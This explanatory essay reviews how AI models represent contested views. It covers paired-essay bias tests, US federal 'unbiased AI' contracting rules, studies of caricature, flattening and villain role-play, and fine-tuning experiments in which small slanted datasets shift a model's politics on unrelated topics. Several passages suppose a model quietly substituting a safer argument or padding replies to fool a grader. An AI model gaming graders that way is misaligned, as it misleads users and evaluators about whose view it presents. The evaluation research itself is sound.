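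| Main argument | A woman has the right to decide what happens to her body | The birth rate is too low and the economy needs workers |
| Would its own side accept it? | Mostly yes | Mostly no |

A grader looking for similar depth, engagement and evidence would probably pass this pair, because both essays are fluent, organised and well sourced. But the essay against abortion doesn't make the argument that most opponents hold, which is that abortion kills a human being, whether or not the country needs more people. It values children as future taxpayers, and many opponents would find that insulting.

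A model asked to argue against abortion might write about the birth rate because that is a safer subject and its training has made it likely to avoid calling abortion killing. The substitution would be hard to notice for anyone who doesn't hold the anti-abortion view, including a grader with the same training.

The measure can also penalise a faithful answer. Someone's only reason for thinking shops should close on Sundays might be that God commanded a day of rest. A short essay could state this view completely, but it would seem less helpful next to a long essay on consumer choice and retail jobs. A model trained to score well would therefore add paragraphs about tired shop workers, which might make the case more persuasive to other people but less like the believer's own.

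The obvious remedy is to have each side's supporters judge the essay written for them, but their raw ratings aren't comparable. In Brand and colleagues' study, vegans rated genuine arguments for their own side at 6.00 and non-vegans at 4.49. A tester should therefore measure how far the model falls short of genuine arguments:

shortfall = supporters' rating of genuine arguments − supporters' rating of the model's

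If vegans gave a model's essay 5.8 and non-vegans gave its other essay 4.4, the ratings would differ by 1.4 points. But the shortfalls would be only 0.20 and 0.09, so the model would have represented the two groups about equally well. Collecting these ratings costs much more than asking GPT-5 and requires recruiting vegans, but a tester could do it for a sample of the 1,350 pairs.

### When the evidence favours one side

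Equal treatment is harder to define when one side has better evidence. Suppose one user asks for research showing that immigrants commit more crime than people born in the United States, and another asks for research showing that they commit less. Most American research supports the second claim. An honest model would tell the first user that there is little good evidence for the claim and that most studies find the opposite, and would give the second user a list of solid studies.

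Those replies differ in the strength of their evidence, which is one thing Anthropic's grader compares. A model could get a better grade by padding the first reply with weak studies or by leaving good ones out of the second. Either would conflict with Anthropic's other aim of factual accuracy. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by penalising lopsided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but, as with VAL-Bench, someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

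For questions about evidence, equal treatment should mean applying the same standards to both sides. A model that dismisses a small study that embarrasses liberals should also dismiss an equally small one that embarrasses conservatives. A fair test would also need claims on which the evidence goes against the left, such as the claim that rent control increases the supply of rental housing.

A tester could measure this by collecting 50 factual claims on which the evidence favours conservatives and 50 on which it favours liberals. If a model misstated the evidence on ten of the first set and four of the second, its error rates would be 20 and 8 per cent, and the 12-point gap would suggest a lean to the left. A model that said "experts disagree" about all 100 would look balanced in a paired test but would do badly in this one. However, the tester has to establish what the evidence shows, which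 loses the main advantage of paired requests, that they need no answer key.

Persuasive essays are different, because the user has asked for one side. A model can write the best case for restricting immigration without claiming that immigrants are unusually criminal. It could instead argue, as many restrictionists do, that any crime by someone with no right to be in the country was preventable. Equal treatment means that essays for and against restriction can both be one-sided, but neither can invent evidence. If the model adds a factual correction to one essay, it should be equally willing to add one to the other.

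### The American federal rule

In the United States, political neutrality is now also a condition of selling language models to the federal government. MeriTalk reported that in July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directed agencies to use only "unbiased AI". Under the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, models should answer factual questions truthfully and shouldn't favour an ideology, although they may give a partisan judgement if the user's prompt calls for one. A civil servant could therefore still ask for both essays on health insurance.

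The order's main example of a biased ideology was diversity, equity and inclusion, which it blamed for "the suppression or distortion of factual information". A neutrality rule that singles out one side's ideas isn't neutral in its aim, even if it has other merits. Developers noticed the political mood, and Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic was publicising its even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

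In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. This guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts for language models and to create a way for employees to report outputs that break the rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that vendors only have to provide information about how they built, trained and modified their models, and that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. Exceptions include national security systems and models that agencies get under free, open-source licences.

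Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness if the evidence is a paired test, because the vendor could choose the pairs, the grader and the system prompt. Employee reports would be independent of the vendor, but they depend on what employees perceive as slanted. An employee who asks about immigrants and crime might report an accurate answer as a breach of ideological neutrality, while another might report a falsely balanced answer as a breach of truth-seeking.

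Agencies spent 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its procurement staff a letter about them in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. By August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued a revised version in early October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October, as Robles (2026) had reported it would in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon also sent its acquisition leaders guidance on both principles in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). OMB's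 own guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

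## Where representation fails, and where training makes it stick

A paired test can show that a model gives one side worse help than the other, but not why. Suppose someone asks a model to answer as a member of r/childfree and explain why some people get sterilised at 25, and real members reject the answer. The model may never have learned what they think. It may have learned their views but avoid writing them because post-training discouraged such answers. Or it may explain the view well and then spoil the answer by adding a paragraph about people who regret the operation.

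Each fault needs a different remedy, and different comparisons can tell them apart:

| Possible fault | What to compare | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the view | Answers with and without members' own comments in the prompt | The comments improve the answer a lot |
| It knows the view but avoids voicing it | The same model before and after post-training, or writing a statement and recognising one | The raw version does better, or the model recognises statements it won't write |
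| It adds material of its own | The unwanted material and the model's default answer | The same material appears in both |

These comparisons can mislead. For example, members' comments give a model facts, but they also show it that blunt language is acceptable here, so they might help even a model that already had the facts. Most experiments include only one of the comparisons, or part of one.

### Portraits by outsiders

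Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared models' answers with those of people speaking for their own group and of outsiders imitating that group. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 American groups, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. The researchers told four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models) to speak from each group's perspective and collected 100 answers to each question.

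The researchers compared the texts using a program that turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For each model answer, they found the closest answer by a real member and the closest by an imitator, and checked which tended to be closer. They also used five other measures of similarity. With four models, that made 24 comparisons per group for each question.

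One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On two political questions, the models again sounded more like outsiders when they spoke for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, and also for women and Generation Z, but mostly not for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. So models sometimes describe a group as outsiders would, depending on the group and the question.

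Some answers were caricatures, which exaggerate traits people think distinguish a group. Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A visually impaired voter's opinion of immigration probably has more to do with jobs or fairness than with eyesight. Speaking as a Black woman, GPT-4 greeted a friend with "Hey girl!"

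Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or eyesight. When a text contains the words "a blind person", a sighted person may well have written it. They tested this by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since people's names often appear next to what they write. The names generally brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups said, though not for every model. They helped less with White men and women.

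For those groups, then, the models had learned something closer to the members' own accounts, but the label didn't elicit it. A forum's name might work more like a personal name than a demographic label, because members' own posts appear under it. If so, a model may represent the group better when prompted with "r/childfree" than with "people who don't want children", which would be easy to test.

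### Flattening

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, which means portraying a group as more uniform than it is. All four models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. Models answering as non-binary people often wrote that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated answers, and one used both "he" and "they".

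Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem. By the time GPT-4's wording was as varied as people's, its output was gibberish and still varied less in meaning than people's did.

Wang and colleagues blame the way developers train models to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest output, and they expect newer models to have the same problem. This explanation seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Suppose a share p of a group's writers say A and the rest say B, and the model gives A a probability of q. The standard training penalty is, on average,

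penalty = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals p. If 60 per cent of writers say A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.67, while one that exaggerates to 0.9 has a penalty of 0.98. Predicting text therefore teaches a model to match the spread of answers, as far as it can tell which group is writing.

Post-training is a likelier cause. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that raw models simulated survey respondents better than the post-trained versions did. Wang and colleagues found that a small model flattened groups even though its makers had removed moralising answers from its training data, but that model wasn't raw, because it had still learned to chat from generated answers. Whatever the cause, flattening has continued since the models of 2023, as GPT-5.4 also understated how much people in Singapore differ.

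### Villains who lose their temper

If post-training discourages a model from voicing some views, the effect should be strongest for people the model has learned not to resemble. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, looked for it in fiction. They took 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other models then marked every lapse from the character's personality, from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe), and the researchers calculated

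score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_max + 0.15 × T

where D is the total of the marks, D_max is the worst single one, and T is the number of turns of dialogue, since a longer scene has more room for mistakes.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop from paragons to villains is 0.59, a little more than the drop for one extra minor lapse. The effect is consistent but not enormous. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help.

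Yi and colleagues report that models often replaced villains' cunning with aggression, and they suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain hostility. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a paranoid king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool", and the king responded with rage and physical threats. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that played villains best, wrote a tense battle of wits.

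If models do the same with contested views, they might portray an anti-immigration campaigner who argues about wages and rents as merely angry. But playing a fictional poisoner is a different task from stating a real person's opinion, which Yi and colleagues didn't test.

Their figures also give mixed support to the theory that safety training is to blame. They single out the Claude models as heavily safety-trained and disproportionately bad at villains. Yet between flawed but good characters and egoists, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.48, close to the average drop of 0.43, while Grok 4's fell by 0.56 and Qwen3-Max's by 0.65. Models also incurred slightly larger penalties when playing loyal paragons (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), even though no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty.

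The models had profiles describing the characters, so ignorance isn't the obvious explanation. Villains may just be harder to write, because a manipulator has to say one thing while wanting another. Running the same scenes on a model before and after post-training would help settle this. So would showing a model two versions of the scene and asking which suits the queen better. If Claude picked the battle of wits, that would mean it knows how she behaves but doesn't write her that way. The models in the study are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may portray characters better.

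### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

A model can also fail to report a belief because it corrects the belief instead. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) began testing whether models distinguish belief from fact. They published the full results a year later as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. Their benchmark has 13,000 questions, and the published study covers 24 models. A typical item might say, "I believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains. Do I believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains?" The answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true.

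GPT-4o acknowledged the user's belief 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90 per cent for true beliefs to 14.4 per cent for false ones. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

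Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes the results as "fundamental gaps in how language models understand human perspective". But the researchers also asked about other people's beliefs, with sentences such as "Mary believes that…", and the models did much better. These are the falls in performance when the belief was false instead of true, as Nature Asia reports them:

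| Whose belief | Models from before May 2024 | Models from May 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Someone else's ("Mary believes") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

A model that can report Mary's false belief understands that people may believe false things. The newer models had almost stopped making mistakes about Mary, but their answers to users had hardly improved. This suggests that the models habitually correct the person they are talking to.

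The habit is sometimes reasonable. "Do I believe that…?" is an odd question, and a sensible person might take it as a request to check the claim. When the belief is true, "yes" is the right answer on either reading, so the problem appears only with false beliefs. Someone who mentions a false belief about medicine may also need the correction more than the acknowledgement. But a good answer can do both by saying that the user does believe it and that it's mistaken.

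The models in this study are old, and DeepSeek R1's successors may behave differently. Newer evidence suggests that models can track other people's beliefs well. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used a harder task, in which one character has a false belief about a colour, a second character knows the truth, and the model has to say what the second thinks the first believes. Leading models made no mistakes. Models without post-training gave the true colour, and so failed, at every size tested, up to 32 billion weights, while post-trained models with at least about 7 billion weights passed.

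So post-training seems to have brought out an ability, whereas Yi and colleagues suspect that it hides one. According to the study, though, the raw models' failure doesn't prove they lack the ability. If a raw model does better than its post-trained version, that is good evidence of suppression, but if it does worse, it may just be bad at answering questions.

Most questions in benchmarks of community views are about other people's beliefs, such as "What do members of r/childfree believe about regret?" A model's habit of correcting users shouldn't affect its answers to these questions much. The habit matters more when a member asks for help stating a view, because the model may argue with the view instead.

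### Saying too much

A model may describe the requested view correctly but add material from other views. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies this with PerspectiveBench, a set of 1,024 questions drawn from textbooks on physics, biology and history. In the paper, a perspective is a way of explaining something, not a community's opinion. For example, a student might ask only for the economic causes of the fall of Rome and get the barbarian invasions as well.

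Each question has about five valid lines of explanation, of which about two belong to the requested perspective. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked which ones appeared in a model's answer. Precision (P) is the share of the explanations in the answer that the user had asked for, and recall (R) is the share of the requested explanations that the answer included. The score for a question combines them:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

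On the simplest questions, nine of the ten models included at least 90 per cent of what the user had asked for, but about half of what they included was not requested. Across all questions, the models scored between 30 and 47 out of 100. A hypothetical answer that covered every explanation would have scored 57.6, so the models would have scored higher by including everything.

Lack of knowledge can't be the main reason, because precision stayed below 50 per cent for every model even when the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt. Adding an instruction to exclude other perspectives raised GPT-5's precision from 48.8 to 52.3 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 47.5 to 44.1. Making GPT-5 reason harder also lowered its precision.

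Kim and Kim conclude that including the right material and leaving out the rest are separate abilities. They may be right, but their test makes leaving things out unusually hard. The model that wrote the questions had to hint at the perspective without naming the relationship in the answer key. One question is about "the political chain of events" connecting the Balkan crisis, German foreign policy and the rise of socialism, and a good historian might well include something that the key lists under another perspective. The instruction to exclude other perspectives didn't name them. Nobody has measured how well experts would do on the test. Precision wasn't noticeably higher on the questions whose unwanted explanations all three human checkers had accepted as valid and distinct, which is somewhat reassuring.

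The same habit would matter for contested views. Someone who asks why members of r/childfree don't fear regret may get an answer that also gives r/Parenting's view. STEER-BENCH can't detect this, because the model replies with a single letter. OvertonBench would give such an answer a higher score, because it counts how many groups feel represented by one answer. A test of whether a model can stick to one view needs to count the sentences that don't belong, and the tester should tell the model plainly what to leave out. The tester could then ask the same question without naming a perspective. If the unwanted sentences also appear in that default answer, the model is adding its usual material to a view it was only supposed to represent.

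The models that Kim and Kim tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, though the paper is recent.

### From one topic to the rest

A developer may want to fix these failures by training a model on many examples of how a community answers, but this risks making the model give that community's answers to everyone.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such training spreads. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 6,000 new questions on six subjects, including guns, race and science, starting from survey questions in OpinionQA. They also had it write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without naming the political side. They then trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one subject, removing training questions that touched on the other subjects,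 and tested the models on all six.

Training a model on slanted answers about one topic also shifted its answers on others. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, made it lean strongly to the right on science. On a scale from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to 1 (every answer right-leaning), some shifts came close to the maximum of 2. A small amount of data could shift a model. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama-2 from roughly neutral on immigration to about −0.7, although a hundred right-leaning ones hardly moved it on that subject. Even 1,000 slanted answers mixed into 52,000 ordinary ones changed its leaning substantially.

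These shifts probably overstate the change in the models' ordinary answers. The researchers prompted the models for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so they measured which ideology a model chose when told to choose one. They also gave the models the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, and found shifts in the expected directions. But Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are now very old models.

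*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, with milder data. One training set had 200 questions about economics, with dry academic answers that favoured free markets and never mentioned a party or a politician. Other sets gave left-leaning or balanced answers to the same questions. Two more contained 100 questions about music. The right-coded answers favoured country, and the left-coded ones favoured pop, indie and hip-hop.

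The researchers then gave the models OpinionQA's questions, without telling them to answer on anyone's behalf, and scored how closely the answers matched those of Democrats and Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| Training data | Match with Democrats | Match with Republicans | Lean towards Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
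| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.073 |
| Balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 | +0.034 |
| Right-coded music | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.058 |
| Left-coded music | 0.696 | 0.620 | +0.076 |

Training on right-leaning economics nearly erased the model's lean towards Democrats by making it more like Republicans, without making it less like Democrats. Some of that gain may not be political, because the score for matching a party also rises when a model spreads its answers more evenly, and training on balanced answers raised it for both parties.

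The results of training on a taste for country music are harder to explain away. The model moved well away from Democrats, most of all on gun policy. On a German voting quiz, the original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, while the country-music version agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, matching it on 89 per cent of the available points.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers, and then answers other questions as that person would. Simple word association may also contribute. The models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose "right" over "left" at a fork in the road, and "starboard" over "port", although these choices are unrelated to economics.

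When the researchers repeated the training on Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the effects were weaker. The balanced economics answers moved it to the right by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the right-leaning ones did (0.04). So on that model the rightward shift may have come from training on economics, whatever the slant of the answers. Developers also can't assume that a balanced training set will leave a model's politics unchanged.

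### A prompt or a training run

The same study compared further training with a temporary prompt. The researchers put five of the training answers into the original GPT-4.1's instructions and asked it the same test questions. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

On new questions about economics, prompting and training had similar effects. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers 0.21 to the right, and training on right-leaning data moved them 0.26. On ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and health, where the researchers didn't want a change, training moved the answers about 0.2 to the right, while the prompt moved them by only about 0.01 on average.

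The contrast was weaker with left-leaning data, where the prompt moved the model on the other subjects by about 0.15 and training moved it by about 0.2. Part of the prompt's effect may be unrelated to the examples' politics, because five answers about the superiority of classical music also moved the model to the left. Still, only training makes the new leaning present in every user's conversations.

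A prompt that only described the desired character, an economist who values efficient markets, changed the model's tone more than its views. The result was also a kind of caricature, because the model sounded like an economist but did not argue like one. Real examples worked better than the description.

Mixing in ordinary training data reduced the spread but didn't reliably stop it. With one ordinary example for each economics example, the right-leaning model's average shift on other subjects fell to 0.02. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still leaned further left on all ten subjects. The researchers suggest that mixing in ordinary data works better when the training pushes against the model's existing lean.

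### Benchmark answers as training data

A benchmark's answer key can also serve as training data. In STEER-BENCH, training models on the answer key usually raised scores less than putting examples in the prompt. Yet training on a hundred examples was enough to shift the political slant of Llama-2's answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. A developer who trains a model on a forum's answers could therefore change what it tells everyone else, even if it learns too little to represent the forum well.

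This kind of training can therefore lead a model to endorse a view it was only meant to represent, and the developer may not notice. A STEER-BENCH score from prompts that name a forum, such as r/childfree, doesn't measure how the model answers when the forum isn't mentioned, and a benchmark on children and pets won't detect a new opinion about gun control. The score also becomes much less useful as a measure once the model has trained on the questions.

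In 2024, Chen and colleagues released their questions but withheld the slanted answers as a precaution. The makers of a community benchmark could do the same and score models on request, though outsiders would then find it harder to check the answer key.

Developers who do train on such data could name the community in every example and include the opposing community's answer to the same question. The name would then be the only clue to which answer to give, so training would push the model to tie each view to its holders. In both studies of spreading slant, the training answers came from one side and weren't labelled with the group that held those views. Training on a single forum's posts, as the maker of GPT-4chan did with 4chan, has the same weakness. Labelled pairs seem likely to work better, but neither study tested them.

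Whatever data a developer uses, they can check its effect with little effort by asking the model several hundred questions before and after training and comparing the answers. The questions name no community, and most are on subjects that the training data doesn't mention. Putting a few of the training examples in a prompt beforehand can roughly indicate which way the answers will shift, but it can miss a large shift, as it did with the right-leaning economics answers.

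## Does presenting a view lend it legitimacy?

A model can represent a view accurately, keep its own default answers unchanged, and still raise the view's standing among its readers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why some parents refuse the measles vaccine. It replies that these parents have read about children who changed after the injection, feel that doctors dismiss such stories, and think a mother knows her child better than a health department does. This is a fair report of what the parents believe, but the person who asked used to think of them as cranks and now thinks they may have a point.

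The worry is an argument with three steps, which researchers can test separately:

1. People trust the chatbot, and it presents the view well.
2. They infer that the view is more respectable, credible or common than they had thought.
3. They become readier to hold the view, or to voice it.

Presenting a view can legitimize it, making it seem more acceptable to hold, without persuading anyone. For example, a reader who has privately doubted a vaccine for years might start mentioning her doubts to friends after seeing a model present them, because she no longer expects her friends to be shocked. Most experiments measure only whether people changed their minds, so they would miss this effect.

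### A platform as evidence

Philosophers have discussed whether presenting a view lends it legitimacy mainly in debates about no-platforming, or stopping someone from speaking at a university or similar venue because of their views. *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (Levy, 2019) argues that an invitation to speak is itself evidence for what the speaker says.

Levy's argument depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how people formed a belief and how reliable they are. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one works out that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. Both should become less confident, even though neither has learned anything new about the prices. Similarly, a university's invitation is evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere, before the audience has heard any arguments.

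Speakers gain this credibility because someone selected them, so a man on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner, whom nobody selected, gains none. Levy's other example is *Root Cause*, a documentary which claims that root canal treatment causes cancer. It gained a little credibility from being on Netflix and Amazon, which choose what they show, but would have gained none from YouTube, where anyone can upload a video.

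Rebutting a speaker doesn't remove the evidence provided by the invitation itself. If a university invites a climate sceptic and then a climatologist who refutes him, the audience may reject his arguments but still know that the university thought he was worth inviting. Learning that he was invited because he was the dean's cousin would do more to weaken that evidence. Levy concludes that when we know a view is false, giving it a platform creates misleading evidence, which is sometimes a good enough reason to refuse. This argument depends on someone having already decided which questions are closed.

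The argument is weaker when a user asks a chatbot about a particular group, such as parents who refuse vaccines. The user chose the group, and the chatbot would have described almost any other on request. A librarian who fetches a book for a reader isn't recommending it. The argument is stronger when the user asks whether the vaccine is safe and the model lists the parents' view among the reasonable answers, because the model chose to include it. It is also stronger if a chatbot often refuses to describe views, since users may assume that the ones it does describe have passed a check.

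No-platforming got its name in the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students barred the fascist National Front from speaking on campuses. People usually defend the practice by saying that certain speakers cause harm. In *No Platforming* (2018), Simpson and Srinivasan defend some exclusions on other grounds. They doubt that the harm defence will convince many people, because it requires deciding which harms count and how far speakers are responsible for what their listeners do. Probably only people who already want to exclude the speaker will accept the answers.

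Simpson and Srinivasan appeal to academic standards. Universities routinely restrict speech by content, as when editors reject papers and departments decide who may teach. A crank is free to speak in public, but a history department doesn't have to let him teach a course. On their view, academic freedom includes the freedom of experts to make these decisions, so excluding an incompetent speaker can be consistent with it.

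A chatbot resembles a university in some ways and a public square in others. Academic standards are a good reason for it not to teach creationism as geology, but they aren't a reason to avoid describing creationism. A religious studies lecturer might describe it every year without lowering those standards. A first-person speech by an imaginary creationist is closer to a guest lecture, except that the user chooses the speaker.

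### The case for hearing a view at full strength

Mill wanted people to hear arguments from believers because he thought only believers would "do their very utmost" for them. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, use this point against Levy and against Simpson and Srinivasan. They cite evidence that people tend to distort views they dislike, often by making them more extreme. If students hear a view only from teachers who reject it, they may learn to refute a caricature and be unprepared when they meet someone who holds the real view.

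A distorted account also wrongs the people it describes. If a mother refuses a second dose because her son had a seizure after the first, it is unfair to describe her as hating science, even if she is mistaken about the danger. That description is also useless to a nurse trying to change the mother's mind, because the nurse will be answering an objection the mother never made.

People may benefit less from hearing an opposing view, even an accurately worded one, when they know the speaker doesn't hold it. Peters and Nottelmann describe an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues in which 47 people discussed in groups how much compensation to give someone injured in an accident. In each group, one person secretly worked for the researchers and argued for a high payment, always from the same script. The others came up with more thoughts on both sides of the question when they thought this person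 was sincere than when they knew the person was playing devil's advocate. People who know that a chatbot is only representing a view may treat it as a devil's advocate, so they might learn less from it than from a believer using the same words. The experiment was small, however, and didn't involve chatbots.

Excluding a view can also provide misleading evidence. Peters and Nottelmann argue that no-platforming makes people suspect that politics determines what a university teaches, which may lead them to distrust its research on other subjects. In a reply to a reader, Levy accepts this risk but adds that providing a platform is also risky, since creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just so they could say the debates took place. He thinks it is partly an empirical question which risk is greater, and that the answer may differ between issues.

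Xin (2026) questions the idea that people should debate open questions and drop settled ones in *Not up for debate*. Evidence can settle a question that much of the public still disputes, as with climate change. In that case, refusing to engage may look like contempt and further reduce trust in universities. Debating an open question can also silence people if one side's arguments add to a stigma that makes members of the other side afraid to speak. Xin notes that there is little evidence about the direct effects of no-platforming.

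Peters and Nottelmann think there are good reasons on both sides and that nobody has weighed them properly. The case for giving a full account of a view seems stronger when a chatbot answers a direct question than when a university chooses a speaker, because the user has chosen the view and a caricature would do just as much damage.

### False balance

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether quoting one expert on each side makes people think experts are more divided than they are. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per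 cent disagreed. The panel was split on the other two statements.

Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, with labels explaining how Koehler had chosen the comments. On the nearly unanimous statements, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed much less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the statements that divided the panel, the comments made little difference. Putting the percentages before or after the comments didn't change how much agreement people saw.

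When Koehler asked how many of 20 more economists would agree, the comments had no clear effect of this kind. People may have remembered the percentages reasonably well and still felt that the profession was divided. He found smaller effects in three experiments with film reviews, where participants saw a summary of the critics' scores and estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Reading one very positive and one very negative extract lowered their estimates for well-reviewed films by 1.6 to 4.9 points. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each extract, which made them pay attention to it.

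These results are evidence that people treat the presentation of a view as a sign that it is credible. Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, so the results aren't evidence that presenting a view persuades people of it. The earlier studies he reviews mostly found similar effects with newspaper articles about vaccines and autism, but results on other subjects were mixed. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that balanced coverage can also lead people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

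A chatbot that gives each view its own paragraph could easily have the same effect. Under Overton pluralism, a model gets credit for covering every reasonable view, and two paragraphs of equal length look much like Koehler's pair of comments. His results apply less directly to an answer that describes a single community, such as parents who refuse vaccines, because it doesn't set one expert against another.

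### What people say in public

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, compare people's private and public behaviour to separate legitimising a view from persuading people of it. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Hillary Clinton had won the county in the 2016 presidential election and Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area, so they could truthfully tell some participants that Clinton had won locally and others that Trump had.

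They then offered each participant a dollar for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half the participants anonymity and led the other half to think that people in the area might see their names and decisions on a website.

| Local winner mentioned | Donated when anonymous | Donated when others might see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 30% | 20% |
| Trump | 31% | 33% |

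If hearing about Trump's win had persuaded people to oppose immigration, anonymous donations should have risen, but they hardly changed. Public donations rose by 13 percentage points. Subtracting the change in private gives the effect on people's willingness to act openly:

(33 − 20) − (31 − 30) = 12 percentage points

The news also changed people's estimates of how common anti-immigrant views were. When asked what share of Pittsburgh voters would agree with an anti-immigrant statement, people told of Clinton's win guessed 43 per cent on average, and people told of Trump's win guessed 50. In another experiment, the researchers gave people different information about how popular anti-Muslim views were locally and found a similar pattern.

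The Pittsburgh experiment couldn't show whether Trump's win had made the donation more acceptable or Clinton's had made it more shameful. An earlier version from around the 2016 election suggests that Trump's popularity was responsible. Before the election, people who had heard nothing about his rising popularity donated less when someone could observe them, and that difference disappeared after he won.

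The researchers also studied how other people react to someone who expresses such a view. They asked roughly 1,800 Democrats to each split two dollars with someone who had made the anti-immigrant donation. The Democrats gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly in an area where Trump won. They may have done so without thinking any better of the view. A person who donates publicly in such a place could be trying to fit in, so the donation reveals less about what that person believes.

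This experiment is the best evidence that people become more willing to voice a view when they think it is common. It doesn't show that a chatbot's answer would have this effect. An election result is a very clear sign of what the neighbours think, but an account of why some parents refuse vaccines may not change anyone's estimate of how many do.

### Experiments with models

Studies of people reading text from language models have mostly measured persuasion. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) tested messages about divisive American political issues on 4,955 participants. GPT-4 wrote some persuasive messages using a political party's language and beliefs, and others without playing a role. Overall, the two kinds of message didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness, and GPT-4 did about as well as human experts in persuasion.

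Acting as a partisan therefore doesn't seem to make a model's argument much more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring about tests that ask a model to answer as a member of a group, though GPT-4 is now a very old model. But both kinds of message were meant to persuade, so the study can't show what happens when a model only explains what a party believes.

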